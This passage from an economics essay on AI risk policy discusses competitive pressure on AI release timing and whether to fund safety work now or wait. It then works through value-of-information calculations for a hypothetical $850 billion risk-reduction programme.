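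Companies have little reason of their own to wait. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, they adopt new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build advanced AI in which a catastrophe harms every competitor equally, whoever causes it. The harm therefore cancels out when each company compares moving first with moving second, so it doesn't affect when they release their AI at all.

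### When to start spending on safety

Uncertainty can justify adopting AI slowly, since it can still be adopted later. The same reasoning doesn't justify delaying spending on safety work, because the option of using that work is lost if the danger arrives before the work is ready.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build their capacity to deal with AI early, because if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late to respond in proportion. Some of this early work may also be cheap compared with emergency measures later, although that depends on knowing what will be useful.

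Waiting may make safety research more productive, because researchers will have better AI to study and to help them. Later work also has less time to go out of date. Gan weighs these advantages against the danger from models that companies build and use in the meantime. A late pause can't undo an earlier breach of a risk limit. Waiting for better evidence still has some value in the model, because a regulator who is sure that safety research works well can allow a shorter pause. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services if productivity is the lowest at which the policy of doing safety research first can meet both commitments. If the regulator knows that productivity matches the central estimate, the smallest loss to customers under that policy is 4.1%.

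Climate economists face a similar choice between cutting emissions now and waiting for better science. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when learning is slow and dangerous tipping points could arrive soon.

### What a better estimate is worth

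The value of waiting for information can be calculated for the $850 billion programme. Suppose the baseline risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 5%. Measured in multiples of the programme's cost, the results are:

| | Risk of 0.01% | Risk of 5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the programme now | −0.96 | +19 | 9.02 |
| Learn the true risk, then decide | 0 | +19 | 9.5 |

Perfect information is worth the difference, which is 0.48 times the cost, or $408 billion. All of that value comes from avoiding the programme if the risk turns out to be 0.01%.

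This assumes that nothing is lost by waiting. Suppose instead that the programme runs for ten years, each year accounts for a tenth of the cost and a tenth of the benefit, and the government can't make up for lost time. If learning the true risk takes a year, waiting lowers the expected net benefit to 8.55 times the cost, which is less than the programme would yield if funded immediately. Waiting is worthwhile only if the answer arrives within about six months.

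The government can do better than with either option by starting now and stopping after a year if the risk turns out to be 0.01%, which gives an expected net benefit of 9.45. This keeps nearly all the value of the information without giving up a year of protection. The advantage would be smaller if most of the programme's cost came at the start.

Real studies are also sometimes wrong. Suppose a study identifies the true risk 90% of the time. If it reports a risk of 0.01%, there is still a 10% chance that the risk is 5%, so the mean is about 0.51% and the programme is still worth funding. The government would fund it whatever the study found, so the study has no value for this decision. It would have to be right more than about 95% of the time to have any.

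If every credible value of the risk is above 0.25%, even a perfect estimate of it has no value for choosing between funding the programme and doing nothing, but information about how well the programme works can still be valuable. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk is 1%, but the programme is equally likely to remove a tenth of it or none. Finding out whether the programme works before paying for it would be worth $425 billion, half the programme's cost.

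A better estimate of the risk can also help set the budget. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.3% or 5%, and the government can buy the programme in rounds. The first round is worthwhile either way, but the best number of rounds is two if the risk is 0.3% and 29 if it is 5%. If the government doesn't know which is true, it should buy 23. Learning the true risk before choosing would be worth about $6.2 trillion, if the answer came without delay.
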